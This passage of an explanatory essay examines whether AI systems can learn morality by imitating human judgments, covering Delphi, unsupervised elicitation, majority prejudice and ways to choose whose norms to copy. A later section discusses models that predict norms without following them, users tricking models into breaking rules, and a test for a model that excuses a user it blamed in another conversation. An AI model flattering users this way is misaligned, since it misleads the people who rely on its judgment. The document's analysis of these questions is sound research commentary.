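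Agreement can also hide a prejudice. Suppose 3% of a subreddit's voters belong to some minority, and all the other voters look down on that minority. A post whose verdict depends on that prejudice could get 97% agreement and stay in the dataset.

The models were poor at recognizing disputes. Hendrycks and colleagues collected about 1,000 posts on which voters had split, and checked whether the models were less certain about these than about clear cases. If you took one post of each kind and picked the one a model was less certain about, you would find the disputed post between 56% and 69% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. These are old models, and newer ones can often describe how a group's opinions divide.

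### What base models can already judge

If people's shared norms are in the pretraining text, a base model may not need anyone to teach it those norms again. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced a way to test this, in which a model labels examples without seeing any human answers. The procedure starts with a few random labels, proposes labels for one example after another, and mostly keeps the changes that raise a score. In simplified form, the score is

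Σ log p(labelᵢ | exampleᵢ, all the other labels) − penalty for contradictions

The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the rest. The penalty applies if, for example, the labels rank A above B and also B above A.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied this method to four open base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using 2,024 statements from the Norm Bank, a large collection of crowd workers' moral judgments. The models' labels agreed with the workers' at least 81% of the time, more often than the chat versions' labels did. Without the method, the smallest Llama model did only slightly better than chance when asked for its verdicts. The method raised a Mistral model's accuracy from 67% to 96% on the commonsense part of ETHICS, but only from 49% to 60% on choosing the more pleasant of two events.

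These results suggest that the models had learned many of the judgments before any training as an assistant. However, both datasets had been public for years, so the models may have seen some of the answers. Mistral matched the labels more closely than the Indian workers had, although on a different sample. The model could have done so by absorbing English speakers' norms or by memorizing part of the test. Testing the models on newly written scenarios would help separate the two explanations.

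A coherent set of labels can also be wrong. If a forum's members consistently look down on some group, their judgments are easy to predict from one another and need not conflict. The method may also find a different pattern from the one the researchers want. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) asked models whether political claims were true. With nearly all the methods tested, the labels matched the claims' political leaning better than their accuracy. A developer who asks a model what is right could similarly get an answer about what sounds polite.

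### Staying near familiar behavior

Another argument for copying is that people's ordinary behavior rules out many bad ideas that nobody thinks to forbid. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, recalls an old thought experiment by Yudkowsky. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be farther from its center, and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out. The wish left out nearly everything the person cared about, including the mother's health.

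A system that imitated rescuers would carry a woman out of a building because that is what rescuers do. It would give almost no probability to throwing her from a window, even if nobody had written a rule against it. PPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model relies on a similar idea.

Staying close to familiar human behavior protects against bizarre harm better than ordinary harm, because familiar behavior includes bullying and fraud. This protection also weakens over a long conversation as errors compound.

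### Delphi

Copying can also seem fairer than having a few experts or employees decide what a system should value. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) tried copying with Delphi, a program from the Allen Institute for AI that gives a short moral verdict on a situation. It rates killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

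Delphi learned from the Norm Bank's 1.7 million judgments. About 1.5 million came from Social Chemistry, a dataset in which crowd workers wrote rules of thumb about everyday situations. Many of the situations came from Reddit's r/AmITheAsshole, but the workers supplied the judgments, so Delphi's verdicts mostly reflected the norms of educated, white crowd workers in the United States.

In a test on 1,000 new examples, three crowd workers judged whether each answer was plausible, and the majority decided. Delphi scored 92.8%. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 60.2%, or 82.8% with examples in its prompt. This standard is easier to meet than predicting what each worker would have said, because people can find more than one verdict plausible.

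*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy on an automatic test after training on just 0.1% of the examples, and 93.2% after training on all of them. Delphi started from a model that already had general language ability and common sense, so this result also suggests that it had much of the relevant knowledge before its moral training.

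The public soon found cases the test had missed. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as acceptable and spending $15 billion as unacceptable. Users also got racist and sexist verdicts, and some that favored genocide. Within days the institute added a disclaimer, and it later required visitors to accept terms before asking questions.

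To measure prejudice systematically, the researchers combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them. The rate was highest for groups defined by wealth or class, at 6.1%. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the overall rate fell to 0.2%. Someone could reject the first wording because poor people are often denied their rights in practice, without thinking that they deserve fewer. Some of the apparent prejudice may therefore have come from confusing a descriptive norm with an injunctive one.

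Alizadeh and colleagues gave newer models the same kind of test. The base models failed on 12.0% of statements and the chat versions on 9.9%. Unsupervised elicitation reduced the failure rate to 4.1%, but it helped least with religion, sexual orientation and gender identity. The comparison is rough because the studies tested different kinds of model, but human labels seem to have given Delphi something that the newer models did not reliably produce on their own.

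### When a prediction becomes a verdict

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, objected to the whole approach. Jiang and colleagues had called Delphi a model of descriptive ethics, meaning it describes people's moral judgments without endorsing them. But a program that answers "it's wrong" to a new question gives a verdict, whatever its designers intended. Diverse opinions are useful in a survey, which aims to record disagreement, but a program that has to give one answer must discard some of them.

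Talat and colleagues compare this with a famous contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess was very close. Someone can weigh an ox to check the guesses, and a game of chess has a result, but moral questions have no such measurement.

The critics also pointed out that some of Delphi's verdicts weren't moral. It called drinking soy milk "bad" for someone allergic to soy, which is medical advice. Jiang and colleagues reply that recent work in moral psychology finds no clear boundary between moral norms and other social norms, so they included both. That is reasonable for a study of what people say, but someone who receives a verdict needs to know whether it is medical or moral.

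In 2025 the researchers described Delphi more cautiously, as a system that predicts the judgments of American participants, and wrote that it "certainly is not ready" to guide people's daily decisions. This answers the complaint about the demonstration website more fully than the complaint about the method. In one of their experiments, another model wrote five possible next sentences for a story, and the researchers used Delphi's scores to choose among them. The stories became kinder, but the method used predictions of what people approve of to determine what characters did.

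### Majorities and reflection

The average judgment often reflects the majority's view, and majorities can be wrong about minorities. Talat and colleagues give the example of prejudice against Roma people, which most people share in some parts of Europe. A model that learned this prejudice would represent public opinion accurately but give bad advice about how to treat a Roma neighbor. Talat and colleagues add that people once widely accepted slavery, and that societies change such norms through argument. A program that copies current judgments gives people no way to contest them.

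One reply is that experts and company employees can be prejudiced too, and a large corpus at least includes people who object and may include their reasons. Delphi's training data reduced most disagreements to short verdicts, whereas a language model trained on whole threads can learn the arguments on both sides. But if the model usually gives the most common answer, the objectors' reasons may appear only when a user asks for them.

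People in the majority might not endorse their own judgments on reflection. They may post in anger, vote hastily, or apply a rule to strangers that they would reject for themselves. Votes on who behaved badly are better evidence of what people approve of than a record of what people do, but they are still first reactions.

Jiang and colleagues accept much of this, and turn to the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 Rawls proposed looking for common patterns in people's judgments of particular cases. He later argued that principles of justice should also correct those judgments, and that people should revise both until they fit together, a method called reflective equilibrium. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly suggest that ethical theories can help settle conflicts between everyday intuitions. Imitation supplies only the judgments, so someone still has to choose the principles, which makes copying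 less appealing as a way to keep a small group from picking the values.

### People missing from the record

Even a good method of averaging can't recover opinions that nobody wrote down. A few users write most political posts, and many people who object to an offensive comment never reply. Paying crowd workers for their judgments partly avoids this problem, but crowd workers are another narrow group.

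Defenders of copying can answer that who is in the sample matters little where norms are widely shared. The Indian workers' agreement with the ETHICS labels supports this argument for clear-cut cases. The argument stops working where norms vary between countries. Delphi correctly treated a kiss on the cheek as a normal greeting in France and a rude one in Vietnam, but it also treated eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people consider it unclean.

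A dataset from another country can fill some of these gaps. However, *JETHICS* (2025), which presents a Japanese ethics dataset, warns that neither training on the dataset nor answering its questions correctly guarantees that a model understands Japanese morality. The dataset may also contain biases, including about gender.

### Knowing a norm and acting on it

A model can predict a norm accurately without following it. After the release of GPT-4 in 2023, researchers argued over how much this matters. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had long warned that advanced AI would be hard to make safe, partly because human values are complex. Barnett argued that GPT-4 could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, and would openly share its judgment when asked. Barnett concluded that specifying human values was easier than the institute had suggested,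 but didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about them.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a very capable system to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He thought the hard part was making a system pursue those things, and that the complexity of human values makes this harder because there is more to get right. Another critic said that a program could also phone a random stranger and ask what is good, and that nobody would regard this as progress on AI safety. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger would be slow and would know little about the decision, while a language model can judge an action using the same knowledge it uses to plan it.

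One participant asked what evidence could show that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and has none of its own. Another thought that current models do care about people's preferences in some sense, and that the issue is whether this would persist in unfamiliar situations and under strong pressure. This participant would find reason for optimism if users could not trick a model into breaking its rules, even when the model had no separate filters.

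This version of the question is the most useful to an examiner because it concerns behavior. An examiner can ask a model to judge a quarrel between two strangers, then start a new conversation as one of them, tell the same story and ask for support. If the model blames that person in the first conversation and excuses them in the second, it has learned the norm but doesn't apply it reliably. Elicitation results cannot show whether a model applies the norm reliably, because they measure how it labels statements, not how it treats the person it is talking to.

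### Situations people have not faced

Imitation works best where people have left examples. Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on 259 situations with added details, such as ignoring a friend's phone call during working hours, and found it 16.1 percentage points more accurate than GPT-3. When a detail changed people's verdict, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction, though not always by the right amount.

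These were new combinations of familiar things, and Delphi did worse with stranger ones. The researchers say it made mistakes that people rarely make on questions like "performing genocide if it creates jobs." Few people have ever needed to write that jobs don't justify genocide. The strongest norms may leave the fewest examples, as with forum rules that nobody breaks. One of the models that Hendrycks and colleagues trained to rate how pleasant events are made a similar mistake, rating the death of everyone on Earth as more pleasant than being in a severe car accident.

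Someone who gives a stranger bad advice on a forum affects one person, and others can correct it in the same thread, whereas a chatbot may give the same advice to a million people in private. A norm that works between two strangers, such as giving someone the benefit of the doubt, may need to change at that scale.

Yudkowsky raised a related objection in the exchange with Barnett. He wanted an advanced system to have values such as corrigibility (roughly, accepting correction from people) and a preference for actions with little impact. He argued that human text can't supply these values because humans don't have them. A commenter replied that people do write about such ideas, so a model can learn what they mean. The experiments that added stories about well-behaved AI changed what models chose to do as well as what they knew. But researchers had to decide what good behavior was and generate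 the stories, so this is closer to teaching than to copying.

### Four ways to choose whose norms to copy

Developers can respond to these objections without giving up on imitation. The table compares four ways to do this, using the example of the forum whose 100 members disagree about looking through a partner's phone.

| Remedy | What it assumes | Main cost | Result on the forum |
|---|---|---|---|
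| Choose the demonstrators | Someone can recognize good judgment in advance. | Developers must find the people and defend the choice. | The model adopts the view of whoever the developers choose. |
| Count each person once | Every writer deserves an equal say. | The corpus must record who wrote each comment. | 30% of sampled replies approve, instead of 68%. |
| Keep communities separate | Communities have clear boundaries, and users belong to one of them. | Developers need labels for each community and a way to match users to them. | One version approves and the other disapproves. |
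| Write the norms down | People can agree on rules, and a program can apply them. | Rules take work to write and fit some cases badly. | The answer follows the rule, whatever the members think. |

Jiang and colleagues tested something close to the first remedy. They selected 78,131 questions that the public had asked Delphi, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and had crowd workers correct the wrong answers. Delphi+, a new version also trained on these questions and answers, rejected 0.7% of the statements about human rights, down from 1.3%. The researchers chose the questions more carefully than they chose the workers, so the result supports filling gaps in the subjects covered but doesn't show that one group of demonstrators has better judgment than another. The new questions were also about the same sorts of groups as the test, so one would most expect an improvement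 there.

Counting each person once corrects for people who post constantly, but still leaves out those who never post. It would not have changed the result in the earlier example of silent objectors, because everyone who replied did so once. Counting this way also leaves a majority's prejudice in place. The Norm Bank would be hard to reweight this way, because Jiang and colleagues had no direct access to the people who annotated its source datasets.

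Separate versions of a model for different communities would help with norms such as how to eat in India, where one answer can't suit everyone. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues' work on experts with different priorities gives a mathematical reason not to blend those priorities. But communities have minorities too, and a version that accurately reflects the norms of a town's majority may be hardest on the Roma family who live there. So developers who keep norms separate still need to decide which norms no community may override.

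Written rules can set such limits. Jiang and colleagues' Delphi-Hybrid system uses ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including "do not kill" and "do not cause pain". The system paraphrases a situation and splits it into parts. It then collects Delphi's verdict on each paraphrase and part, adds the verdicts that follow from the rules, and marks the pairs that conflict. Finally, it searches for the set of verdicts that best satisfies the logical constraints.

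Suppose Delphi rates genocide as acceptable if it creates jobs but rates a paraphrase of that description as wrong, and the rule against killing also marks the act as wrong. All three verdicts concern the same act, so they should match. If they count equally, the program can make them consistent by discarding either the one "acceptable" verdict or the two "wrong" verdicts. It discards the "acceptable" verdict because that removes fewer, and the act is judged wrong.

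Adding ten coded rules raised accuracy by 3.7% on difficult questions from the public but lowered it by 2.0% on ordinary Norm Bank examples. The gain is modest for so much added complexity, and the researchers had to choose the rules and how to code them. But a person who disagrees with a verdict can see which rule or prediction produced it, and a developer can change that rule without collecting another million judgments.
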